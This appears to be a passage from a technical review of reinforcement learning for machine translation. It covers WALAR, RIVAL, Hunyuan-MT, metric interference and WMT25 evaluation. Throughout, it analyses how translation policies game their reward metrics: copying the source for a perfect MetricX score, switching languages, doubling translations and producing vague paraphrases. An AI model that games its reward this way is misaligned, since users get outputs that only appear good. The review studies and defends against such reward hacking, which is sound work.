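A policy would drift toward copying the source because the input to MetricX-24 does not name the language the user wants. A copy also contains everything in the source and adds nothing, and the damaged translations in MetricX-24's training data do not include copies of the source. Since 0 is the best possible score, a correct translation can at best tie with a copy that scores 0. If all eight samples are copies, their scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer changes the policy.

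The closest measurement of copying is the share of outputs in the wrong language. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model for translation between more than 100 languages, with MetricX as the only reward. The share, measured with an automatic language identifier, rose from 7.67 to 92.43 per cent. This figure includes paraphrases of the source and translations into a third language as well as copies, so it is an upper limit on copying. The average output also shrank from 83 to 40 tokens, while the references averaged 62.

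### The WALAR reward

Liu and colleagues' remedy, WALAR, adds two checks to the MetricX score. One compares the words of the source and the translation. BGE-M3, a multilingual language model, converts each word into a vector, and the program links a source word to a translated word if their similarity exceeds a low threshold in both directions. The alignment score is the F1 score of these links, which simplifies to

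r_wa = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the number of links, m the number of words in the source and n the number in the translation. If both have ten words and there are seven links, the score is 0.7. If the translation contains ten more words that correspond to nothing in the source, the score falls to 14/30, or 0.47. If half the translation is missing and four links remain, it is 8/15, or 0.53. The score therefore penalises both added and missing content.

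The published formula does not penalise repetition, however, because it counts links rather than words. If the output contains the ten-word translation twice and each source word links to both copies, there are 14 links and the score rises to 28/30, or 0.93. The software may handle this differently. WALAR's outputs had about the same average length as the references, so the policy apparently did not exploit repetition, though a policy more prone to it might.

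The other check uses a program called GlotLID to identify the language of the translation. In early experiments, GlotLID often missed outputs that mixed two languages. The alignment score encourages such outputs because a copied word aligns perfectly with itself. Liu and colleagues therefore first run MaskLID, a tool that finds passages in another language, and remove those passages before the checks.

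If the language is wrong, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is

r = r_qe + 20 × r_wa

where r_qe is the MetricX score. An invented pair shows how the parts work together. A correct translation has a MetricX score of −3 and an alignment score of 0.7, and a copy of the source has a MetricX score of 0 and, presumably, an alignment score of 1.

| Reward | Correct translation | Copy of the source |
|---|---|---|
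| MetricX alone | −3 | 0 |
| MetricX and alignment | 11 | 20 |
| WALAR, with the language check | 11 | −25 |

MetricX alone ranks the copy first by 3 points. Adding the alignment score increases that lead to 9 points, so without the language check this remedy would reward copying even more. With the check, a copy in a group with seven correct translations gets an advantage of −2.65 instead of 2.65.

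WALAR may favour literal translations as a side effect. An increase of 0.1 in alignment adds 2 points, as much as avoiding two minor errors. A good but free translation whose alignment is 0.25 lower than a literal one's loses 5 points, the equivalent of a major error. GRPO compares only translations of the same source, so differences in alignment between language pairs don't matter, but a free translation is still at a disadvantage when its group includes a literal one.

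### What each part of WALAR contributes

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3 with MetricX alone, with MetricX and the language check, and with the full reward. They tested the resulting models on FLORES-101, a set of sentences that professionals translated into 101 languages. The table gives averages for translation from representative languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word pieces instead of words. The xCOMET score counts as 0 if the output is in the wrong language.

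| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| WALAR | 18.11 | 70.25 |

Training on MetricX alone destroyed the model's ability to translate, and the language check prevented this. If 92.43 per cent of outputs were in the wrong language, the rest should have raised the average xCOMET score to about 5, but it was 0.01. The two figures may come from different sets of languages, as xCOMET does not support every language.

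It is less clear how much the alignment score helps. Liu and colleagues write that WALAR is best on both metrics, but the version without alignment has a slightly higher xCOMET score, both here and for translation into the same languages. Alignment does add nearly 6 points of spBLEU. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower spBLEU without it to over-translation. Average length only partly supports this, because the version without alignment produced 79 tokens per translation, while the original model produced 83 and still had a higher spBLEU. WALAR averaged 65 tokens, much closer to the references.

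They also varied the weight of the alignment score. These are averages over both directions on a separate validation set.

| Weight | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | −4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | −5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | −5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | −5.27 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | −5.35 |

A weight of 5 gives about 80 per cent of the gain in spBLEU and the highest xCOMET score. Liu and colleagues chose a weight of 20 because they trust spBLEU more than learned metrics, which the training could have exploited. This is a sensible precaution, but spBLEU also favours literal translations, so it is not a neutral way to decide how strongly to reward them. All the scores fall at a weight of 25, which Liu and colleagues do not explain. The policy may have begun to exploit the alignment score.

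### Results for translation quality

The full evaluation covers 1,414 translation directions. Liu and colleagues applied WALAR to three language models.

| Model | spBLEU before | spBLEU after | xCOMET before | xCOMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca | 17.27 | 19.49 | 64.97 | 71.34 |
| Translategemma-4B-it | 16.01 | 16.97 | 63.16 | 66.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 | 14.25 | 54.06 | 57.90 |

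The gains are much larger for LLaMAX3 than for the other models, and they differ by language. LLaMAX3's spBLEU rose from 12.23 to 18.02 into Turkish and from 13.21 to 17.15 into Swahili, but only from 32.24 to 32.56 into English, which the model already handled well. NLLB-200, an older translation system with 1.3 billion parameters, still has a higher average spBLEU (24.32) than any of these models.

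To check the learned metrics, Liu and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash rate the translations from 0 to 100 with access to the references. LLaMAX3's average rose from 57.25 to 67.03. Output in the wrong language counts as 0, and its share fell by about 3 percentage points. That would explain roughly 2 of the 10 points gained, so most of the gain must come from better ratings for translations in the right language. The figures for wrong-language output are less independent, because GlotLID identified the languages in both the reward and the evaluation.

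Training the model on translations selected with the same reward is a simpler alternative to RL. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each source from the original LLaMAX3, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward and trained the model to imitate it. This raised spBLEU to 18.82, a gain about 70 per cent as large as the one from RL.

Human raters also compared LLaMAX3's translations before and after WALAR training, without knowing which was which.

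| Direction | WALAR better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The human ratings are the best evidence that WALAR improves translation and not just scores, especially into Kannada. The raters were native speakers from the university, but the number of sentences they compared is missing from the study's description, so the uncertainty is unknown. They also did not rate the version without word alignment. The ratings therefore support the reward as a whole, but they don't show whether its alignment score improves quality or mainly makes translations more literal.

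### Adding BLEU or a language-model judge

When references are available, a reward can use them to keep the policy from drifting from the requested translation. Ye and colleagues did this with language models that write out their reasoning before translating. Their reward for the translation is the sum of BLEU and COMET, each scaled from 0 to 1. An output in the wrong format gets −2 instead.

Ye and colleagues chose this sum after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different rewards. With COMET or CometKiwi alone, the reward rose while BLEU fell quickly. They interpret this as reward hacking and say the model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. They do not measure how often it did either, and in the caption to the same results they describe translation quality as improving under every reward. BLEU can also fall because equally good translations use different words, as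 the human ratings by Shu and colleagues showed.

Adding BLEU to COMET can reverse the ranking that COMET gives alone. Suppose one translation has a BLEU score of 0.15 and a COMET score of 0.88, while another has 0.40 and 0.84. COMET alone ranks the first higher, but the sum ranks the second higher, by 1.24 to 1.03. This reversal is right if the first translation is a vague paraphrase, but wrong if it is an excellent free translation. BLEU is also close to zero for a copy of the source or text in another language, so including it reduces the need for a separate language check.

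Adding BLEU to the reward requires a reference translation for every training example. Ye and colleagues used 20,000 sentence pairs from domains such as law, medicine and fiction. With the combined reward, BLEU and COMET rose together. The average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi was 61.99 for the original model, 62.47 after training on examples of reasoning and 64.77 after reinforcement learning. Since two of these metrics are in the reward, the increase is weak evidence of better translation. A translation scholar who commented on ten examples for the study found the reasoning similar to a human translator's in its early steps, but noted inconsistent terminology and limited control of tone.

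The reward includes a penalty for repeating 20-token sequences in the reasoning but not in the translation. Removing this penalty lengthened the average reasoning from 278 to 301 tokens and lowered the quality average by only 0.25. The penalty makes the model more efficient but would not prevent a doubled translation.

Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward with more parts, used to train a translation model for 33 languages. Each translation is scored by xCOMET and by DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that acts as a judge. The two are different kinds of model, so they are less likely to share a flaw. The drawback is that a large model has to process every sampled translation.

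A third component covers terminology, which xCOMET may not capture well. A word-alignment tool identifies important terms, and the reward rises with the share of these terms that appear in both the translation and the reference. WALAR's alignment score instead compares the translation with the source, so it needs no reference, but it counts every word equally.

The last part of the reward is a penalty for repetition. Tencent added it after observing that models tended to repeat themselves late in RL training, which could make training collapse. This fits the doubled translations that Liu and colleagues found. Tencent reports that its models ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT25. That result reflects the whole development process, including extensive training before RL, so it does not show how much any part of the reward contributed.

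### Updating the reward model during training

Additional checks deal with failures that developers already know about. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Bilibili, a Chinese video company, instead retrain the reward model as the policy changes. They wanted to translate colloquial subtitles into English.

Their reward model learns from pairs of translations, not from human ratings. GPT-4o wrote the "strong" translation in each pair and Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model they wanted to improve, wrote the "weak" one. The reward model learns to give the strong translation a higher score, using the loss

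L = −log [exp(r_s) / (exp(r_s) + exp(r_w))]

where r_s and r_w are the two scores. If they are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the strong translation leads by 2, it is 0.13.

The reward model picked the strong translation in 99.5 per cent of pairs, but it did not work well as a reward. The reward kept rising during GRPO training, yet the resulting model translated worse than one trained to imitate GPT-4o, and some of its translations contained text with no basis in the source. When GPT-4o scored the output at different stages of training, its scores followed the reward model's at first and then diverged.

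Li and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to their uniform data and the failure to a shift in the policy's output. The reward model's only examples from Qwen2.5 were weak translations produced before training. It could have distinguished these from GPT-4o's by style alone, a shortcut that stops working once the policy's style changes. Li and colleagues did not test which features the reward model used.

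RIVAL therefore alternates between training the reward model and training the policy. The reward model is trained to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the current policy's translations and some from earlier rounds. The policy is then trained with GRPO to score higher on the updated reward model. If the policy starts producing a kind of output that the reward model overrates, that output becomes a "weak" example in the next round, and the reward model can learn to score it lower.

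The table gives the average grades for the subtitle translations. GPT-4o graded them from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and style.

| Model | GPT-4o's grade | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4o | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, initial round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, first update | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, second update | 3.53 | 66.49 |

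The first update to the reward model helped considerably, but after the second, the grade from GPT-4o fell while the CometKiwi score kept rising. Li and colleagues suspect that learning only which of two translations is better leaves the policy too much freedom.

For a second task, translating WMT texts between Chinese and English, they had the reward model also predict each translation's BLEU score. It predicts the score from the source and the translation, so it needs references only during its own training. The results below are for Chinese to English.

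| Round | BLEU, preferences only | CometKiwi, preferences only | BLEU, with predicted BLEU | CometKiwi, with predicted BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 28.32 | 69.91 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
| First update | 27.65 | 71.19 | 32.90 | 72.37 |
| Second update | 26.73 | 73.28 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

Without the BLEU prediction, BLEU fell in every round as CometKiwi rose, as Ye and colleagues had seen with COMET. When the prediction was included, both scores rose. This comparison is more useful than theirs because CometKiwi was not part of the reward. It suggests that translations can stay closer to the reference without scoring lower on a metric of meaning, although no human rated these translations either.

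The training also affected languages it did not cover. On English-to-German translation, the version with predicted BLEU scored 68.74 on CometKiwi after the second update, compared with 71.53 for the original model. Ordinary supervised training on WMT translations between Chinese and English lowered the score slightly more, to 67.88.

The evidence for RIVAL on subtitles depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the strong translations, supplied the references and graded the results. A policy could therefore get good grades partly by learning to write like GPT-4o. Three volunteers also scored some of the output, and Li and colleagues report that the volunteers' average scores were close to GPT-4o's. This makes the grades more credible, but the averages could be close even if GPT-4o and the volunteers disagreed about individual translations.

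### Computing costs and the KL penalty

The methods differ greatly in what they need. The table compares the three projects for which the details of RL training are most complete.

| | Liu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Li and colleagues, subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts for RL | 254,000 sentences | 20,000 sentence pairs | 60,000 samples |
| Translations needed | None | References | GPT-4o translations |
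| Samples per source | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Processors for the policy | 5 A6000 | 8 A100 | 8 H800 |
| Weight of the KL penalty (β) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |

RIVAL needs the most compute because its reward model has 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the policy, and must be retrained in every round. Li and colleagues used 64 additional processors for this. WALAR needs no translations for training, but it depends on tools that may work poorly for the languages it is meant to help. Its developers excluded target languages that MetricX does not support and those written without spaces between words, except Chinese.

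Liu and colleagues used the same KL penalty in all their experiments, which keeps the policy close to a model that already translates. LLaMAX3 still switched to the wrong language in over 90 per cent of outputs when MetricX was the only reward. A much stronger penalty might have prevented this while also slowing useful changes.

With a better reward, the penalty made little difference to quality. Ye and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 0.05, and average quality stayed between 64.39 and 64.85. Without the penalty, the average was 64.54, though the model's reasoning was less than half as long as with a weight of 0.001.

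## Evaluating a system with the metric it was optimised for

Developers who train a translation system on a metric often evaluate it with the same metric or a closely related one, as Ye and colleagues did. If the training works at all, the score will rise whether or not the translations improve.

This is because a metric's score for a translation h combines the translation's quality and the metric's error:

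M(h) = q(h) + e(h)

Over many ordinary translations, M's positive and negative errors partly cancel out. But a system that favours high values of M favours both good translations and ones that M overrates. If its average score rises from 83 to 86, quality may have risen by 3 points, or it may have fallen by 2 while the error rose by 5.

A second metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose two metrics have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.5. If optimisation raises the first metric's score by 2 points without changing translation quality, the second metric's score can be expected to rise by about 1 point. Metrics built on the same pretrained language model may fail to distinguish the same pairs of numbers, and metrics trained on the same ratings may all learn to score fluent mistranslations too highly.

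In the following invented example, system A translates normally and system B picks the candidate that scores highest on the optimised metric. Each cell gives the score for A and then for B. B's third translation leaves out a clause.

| Sentence | Human raters | Optimised metric | Related metric | Unrelated metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 / 92 | 84 / 87 | 80 / 82 | 60 / 60 |
| 2 | 84 / 86 | 82 / 86 | 78 / 80 | 55 / 56 |
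| 3 | 90 / 62 | 83 / 85 | 82 / 81 | 62 / 55 |
| Average | 88 / 80 | 83 / 86 | 80 / 81 | 59 / 57 |

The raters put A ahead by 8 points, while the optimised metric puts B ahead by 3. The related metric deducts points for the error in the third translation, but too few to stop B from ranking first. Only the unrelated metric ranks A first, as the raters do.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. Normally, a metric M scores a system's output h(x) for a source x against a reference r, giving M(x, h(x), r). Under interference, the score is

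M(x, h(x; M′), r)

where M′ is a metric that influenced the output. It can be M itself or a metric whose errors are related to M's.

A metric influences a system's output directly when it chooses among finished translations, as in reranking or minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. It does so indirectly when it is used to select training data or as the reward in reinforcement learning, since both change the system's weights. Pombal and colleagues expected direct influence to distort scores more. They tested data selection and MBR decoding but not reinforcement learning.

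The data experiment trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. The pairs were either chosen at random or were those that one of three QE metrics scored highest. These are some of the results for English to Chinese. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET, QE | MetricX-23, QE | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 24.36 |
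| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.57 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 26.13 |
| MetricX-23 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 24.04 |

Each QE metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, and Pombal and colleagues conclude that metrics favour such models. In the other three directions (English to German, German to English and Chinese to English), the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored best on all three QE metrics, though they write that these directions support similar conclusions. From German into English, the models trained on the xCOMET and MetricX selections each scored worse than the random baseline on the metric used to select their data. Real differences in the data therefore seem able to outweigh interference through data selection.

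In the MBR experiment, Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from Unbabel, produced 20 candidates per source. The baseline is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word piece. The figures are again for English to Chinese.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX-23 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
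| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

Selecting translations with COMET improved the CometKiwi and MetricX scores but lowered chrF by 3.5 points. We cannot tell from these averages how much of the improvement is real. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which humans preferred MBR translations to greedy ones, and chrF also falls when a good translation uses different words from the reference.

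They therefore looked at individual translations. They compared greedy translations by the 70-billion-parameter Tower-v2 with those by the smaller model, because no metric had influenced the difference between them. In over 70 per cent of cases, COMET and chrF agreed on which translation was better. When they compared the smaller model's COMET-selected translations with its greedy ones, agreement fell to about 63 per cent, and in roughly a third of cases COMET rose while chrF did not. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT shifted COMET scores in the same way, but less.

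Pombal and colleagues attribute this spread to the high correlation between COMET and BLEURT, which is 0.75 across translations of the same source. Correlation does not fully explain it, because COMET correlates more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), yet selecting with COMET lowered chrF and raised CometKiwi. Two metrics can correlate highly because both measure quality well, so their correlation does not show how many errors they share. How the metrics respond to optimisation is more informative than how they correlate on ordinary text.

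### The loss of agreement with human ratings

The WMT24 test included human ratings and one entrant, Tower-v2-70B, that had used COMET for MBR decoding. Tower came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in the human ratings. For English to Chinese, Pombal and colleagues compared its translations with those of four systems that had not used COMET, and then did the same for GPT-4. For a given lead in human score, Tower's lead in COMET tended to be larger than GPT-4's.

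They measured agreement between metrics and raters with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives one p-value for the human scores and another for the metric's scores. A p-value near 0 means the first system is almost certainly better, and one near 1 means the second is. The accuracy is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values, averaged over the pairs. The table covers comparisons of Tower with its strongest rivals, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column gives the results of a correction called MintAdjust.

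| Direction | COMET | xCOMET | MetricX-23 | chrF | MintAdjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.019 | 0.996 |
| English to Spanish | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.585 |
| English to Japanese | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.699 | 0.316 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.788 | 0.266 |
| Average of 11 directions | 0.678 | 0.648 | 0.652 | 0.456 | 0.685 |

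COMET, the metric Tower had used, was no less accurate than xCOMET or MetricX, so replacing it with either would not have solved the problem. The figures were probably identical because the metrics all ranked Tower above every rival with near certainty. In that case, their accuracy depends only on the raters' judgements. It is high for Czech, where the raters also preferred Tower, and low for Japanese, where they mostly did not.

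The chrF results look like the reverse. For Spanish and for Japanese to Chinese, the chrF and xCOMET figures add up to exactly 1, as they would if chrF ranked Tower lower with near certainty in every comparison. Its good results for Japanese are therefore not evidence that it detected the overrated translations. An unrelated metric can have its own bias against text that another metric selected.

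### The MintAdjust correction

Pombal and colleagues designed MintAdjust to estimate what the interfering metric would have given a translation if it had not helped to choose it. They applied it to COMET separately for each language pair:

1. They took translations of the test set that no metric had selected, in this case Tower's greedy ones.
2. They scored these translations with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
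3. They trained a random forest to predict the COMET score from the other four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 1,000 trees with at most four successive splits each.
4. They scored every system's translations with the four other metrics and replaced each COMET score with the forest's prediction. The average of these predictions is the system's corrected score.

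In the invented example, B's third translation scores 85 on the optimised metric. If ordinary translations with similar scores on the other metrics average 77 on this one, its corrected score is 77. If the other two translations' scores are corrected to 85 and 84, B's average falls from 86 to 82. Provided that A's average stays at 83, A now ranks above B, which agrees with the raters' judgement.

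The method needs no human ratings because the forest learns to predict COMET's scores. For the same reason, it can't correct COMET's errors on ordinary translations, such as deducting too little for a wrong year. It also discards any real improvement that only COMET would have detected. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the four input metrics may also overrate the selected translations, but they expect this distortion to be smaller and hope that a varied set of metrics will reduce it.

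On WMT24, the correction raised average accuracy against the strongest rivals only modestly, from 0.678 for plain COMET to 0.685. About 60 per cent of that gain came from Japanese to Chinese, where the corrected metric still mostly disagreed with the raters. When Pombal and colleagues included all of Tower's rivals, the average was practically unchanged, at 0.8278 compared with 0.8277. Accuracy rose from 0.916 to 0.935 for Hindi and from 0.548 to 0.602 for Japanese. For English to Ukrainian it fell from 0.814 to 0.715, lower than every other method except chrF.

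The choice of input metrics matters more than these averages suggest. Accuracy against all rivals reached 0.866 when the forest used only reference-based metrics and was trained on the translations of all the other systems. It was between 0.60 and 0.65 with only word- and character-overlap metrics. However, 0.866 is the best of 18 combinations that Pombal and colleagues tested on the same human ratings, so it needs confirmation on other data. All the tests also involve a single system that used a single metric.

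### The automatic winner of WMT25

A year later, Tencent used reinforcement learning to train Shy-hunyuan-MT, its WMT25 entry, with a reward that included xCOMET-XXL and a DeepSeek-V3 judge. The organisers' automatic ranking combined scores from three learned metrics (xCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL) and two language models (GPT-4.1 and Command A), which graded translations with a version of the DeepSeek-V3 judge's prompt. The ranking therefore used scorers closely related to both parts of the reward.

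*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports human evaluations for 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of them, but the human raters placed it first or statistically tied for first only for Italian and Korean. For Japanese, they ranked it between eighth and twelfth. Kocmi and colleagues suggest the reward used to train the system as a possible reason for the discrepancy.

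The system was still the best entry in ten language pairs in the category for smaller models trained on public data. The ratings show that the metrics exaggerated its lead, but not whether reinforcement learning helped or harmed it, because nobody rated the same model without that training.

The largest discrepancy was in Egyptian Arabic. The table combines the human scores with the metric scores from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025). MetricX scores are negated, so values closer to 0 are better.

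| System | Human raters | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 0.533 | 0.238 | −8.5 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Algharb | 3.2 | 0.645 | 0.328 | −6.5 | 80.0 | 73.9 |

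All three learned metrics ranked the two systems that the raters considered useless above the three that they liked, probably because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. QE metrics without a target-language label tend to miss this, as Kocmi and colleagues point out, but xCOMET and MetricX failed even with a human reference. The failure was not limited to systems known to have optimised a metric, so this case is stronger evidence of a weakness in the metrics than of reward hacking.

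### Human raters

Human raters can detect errors that every metric in a comparison misses, as they did in Egyptian Arabic, but their judgements are noisier in some languages than in others. When several raters scored the same control items, the average correlation between them was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese.

Raters can also apply an irrelevant criterion of their own. A specialist who reviewed the WMT25 ratings for Serbian found non-existent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Some raters had marked every word of a translation as wrong because it was in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for such text ranged from 10 to 90. When the specialist re-rated 40 documents, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT remained near the top, but Claude did notably worse than in the official results.

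Cost also limits human evaluation. The WMT25 organisers could not afford to have people rate every entry, so they used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair, with eight places reserved for smaller models. IRB-MT came 22nd in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic and would have missed the cut without those places, but it came sixth among the systems by human score. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate every entry, with no preselection by metrics. Even then, the raters see only a sample of each system's output and can easily miss rare failures.

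### Metrics of a different family

Like BLEU, chrF exposes gross failures, such as output that is a hotel review or a copy of the source. But chrF measures character overlap with a reference, which a wrong digit barely changes, so it is a poor check for the number errors that COMET tends to miss.

For Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, the WMT25 organisers did not trust learned metrics and used only chrF++. This was the only language pair in which Shy-hunyuan-MT did not come first. Its chrF++ score was 28.8, well below Gemini's 40.6, and the raters gave it 1.7 out of 100. But IRB-MT had almost the same chrF++ score, 28.9, and the raters gave it 59.6. Using chrF++ kept a useless system from winning but did not distinguish it from a mediocre one.

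Pombal and colleagues suggest that organisers could reserve some metrics for evaluation and let developers optimise only the others. They add that this works only if the two groups don't share errors, which is hard to arrange when most learned metrics use similar data and architectures.

### Language models as judges

The prompt for a language-model judge can name the target language, which should help the judge detect text in the wrong language. In Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 was the only one of the five metrics to score all three usable systems above the other two. One of the three was GPT-4.1 itself, but the others were Command A and Gemini, so a preference for its own output cannot fully explain the result. GPT-4.1 still gave 75 points to translations that the raters scored at 3.2. Command A, with the same prompt, gave its highest score in the table to Algharb.

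Translations can also be optimised for the grades of a language model judge. Pombal and colleagues selected Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text. Its average grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A second judge, InstructScore, gave the selected translations a slightly better score than the greedy ones, so judges may share errors too. Some WMT25 participants had used the organisers' judging prompt as a reward, which made it a poor check on their systems.

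### Language identification and reading the output

Language identification can detect when a system scores well with output in the wrong language, but it cannot check meaning and is less reliable for closely related languages. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues used fastText to flag systems whose output appeared to be in the wrong language in over 10 per cent of cases. It flagged 13 systems for Serbian in Latin script, often because it misidentified the text as Croatian or Bosnian. When the organisers converted the same text to Cyrillic, fastText recognised it as Serbian. The warnings about Marathi were more serious, since many of those translations did contain Hindi.

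The risk from copying the source depends on the metric. Liu and colleagues found that MetricX gave copies a perfect score, but in the organisers' test, CometKiwi-XL gave copied sources an average of 0.23, compared with 0.55 for human references. Half a copy followed by half a reference averaged 0.38, the same as half a reference alone. Copying is therefore an unlikely shortcut for CometKiwi-XL, although a policy could still learn to copy individual sources for which this raises the score.

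Reading the outputs with the highest reward is the most direct way to find unexpected shortcuts, such as the hotel reviews and the doubled translations. Small errors of meaning are harder to spot this way, and many of the highest-scoring translations deserve their scores.

A more selective approach is to read translations that score highly on the reward but poorly on an unrelated metric. This still leaves a lot to read. For each metric, the WMT25 organisers divided the systems' scores for each paragraph into ten bands. In 24 per cent of about 370,000 translated paragraphs, the five metrics' highest and lowest bands were at least six apart. The organisers checked whether copying or wrong-language text explained these gaps but found no consistent pattern.
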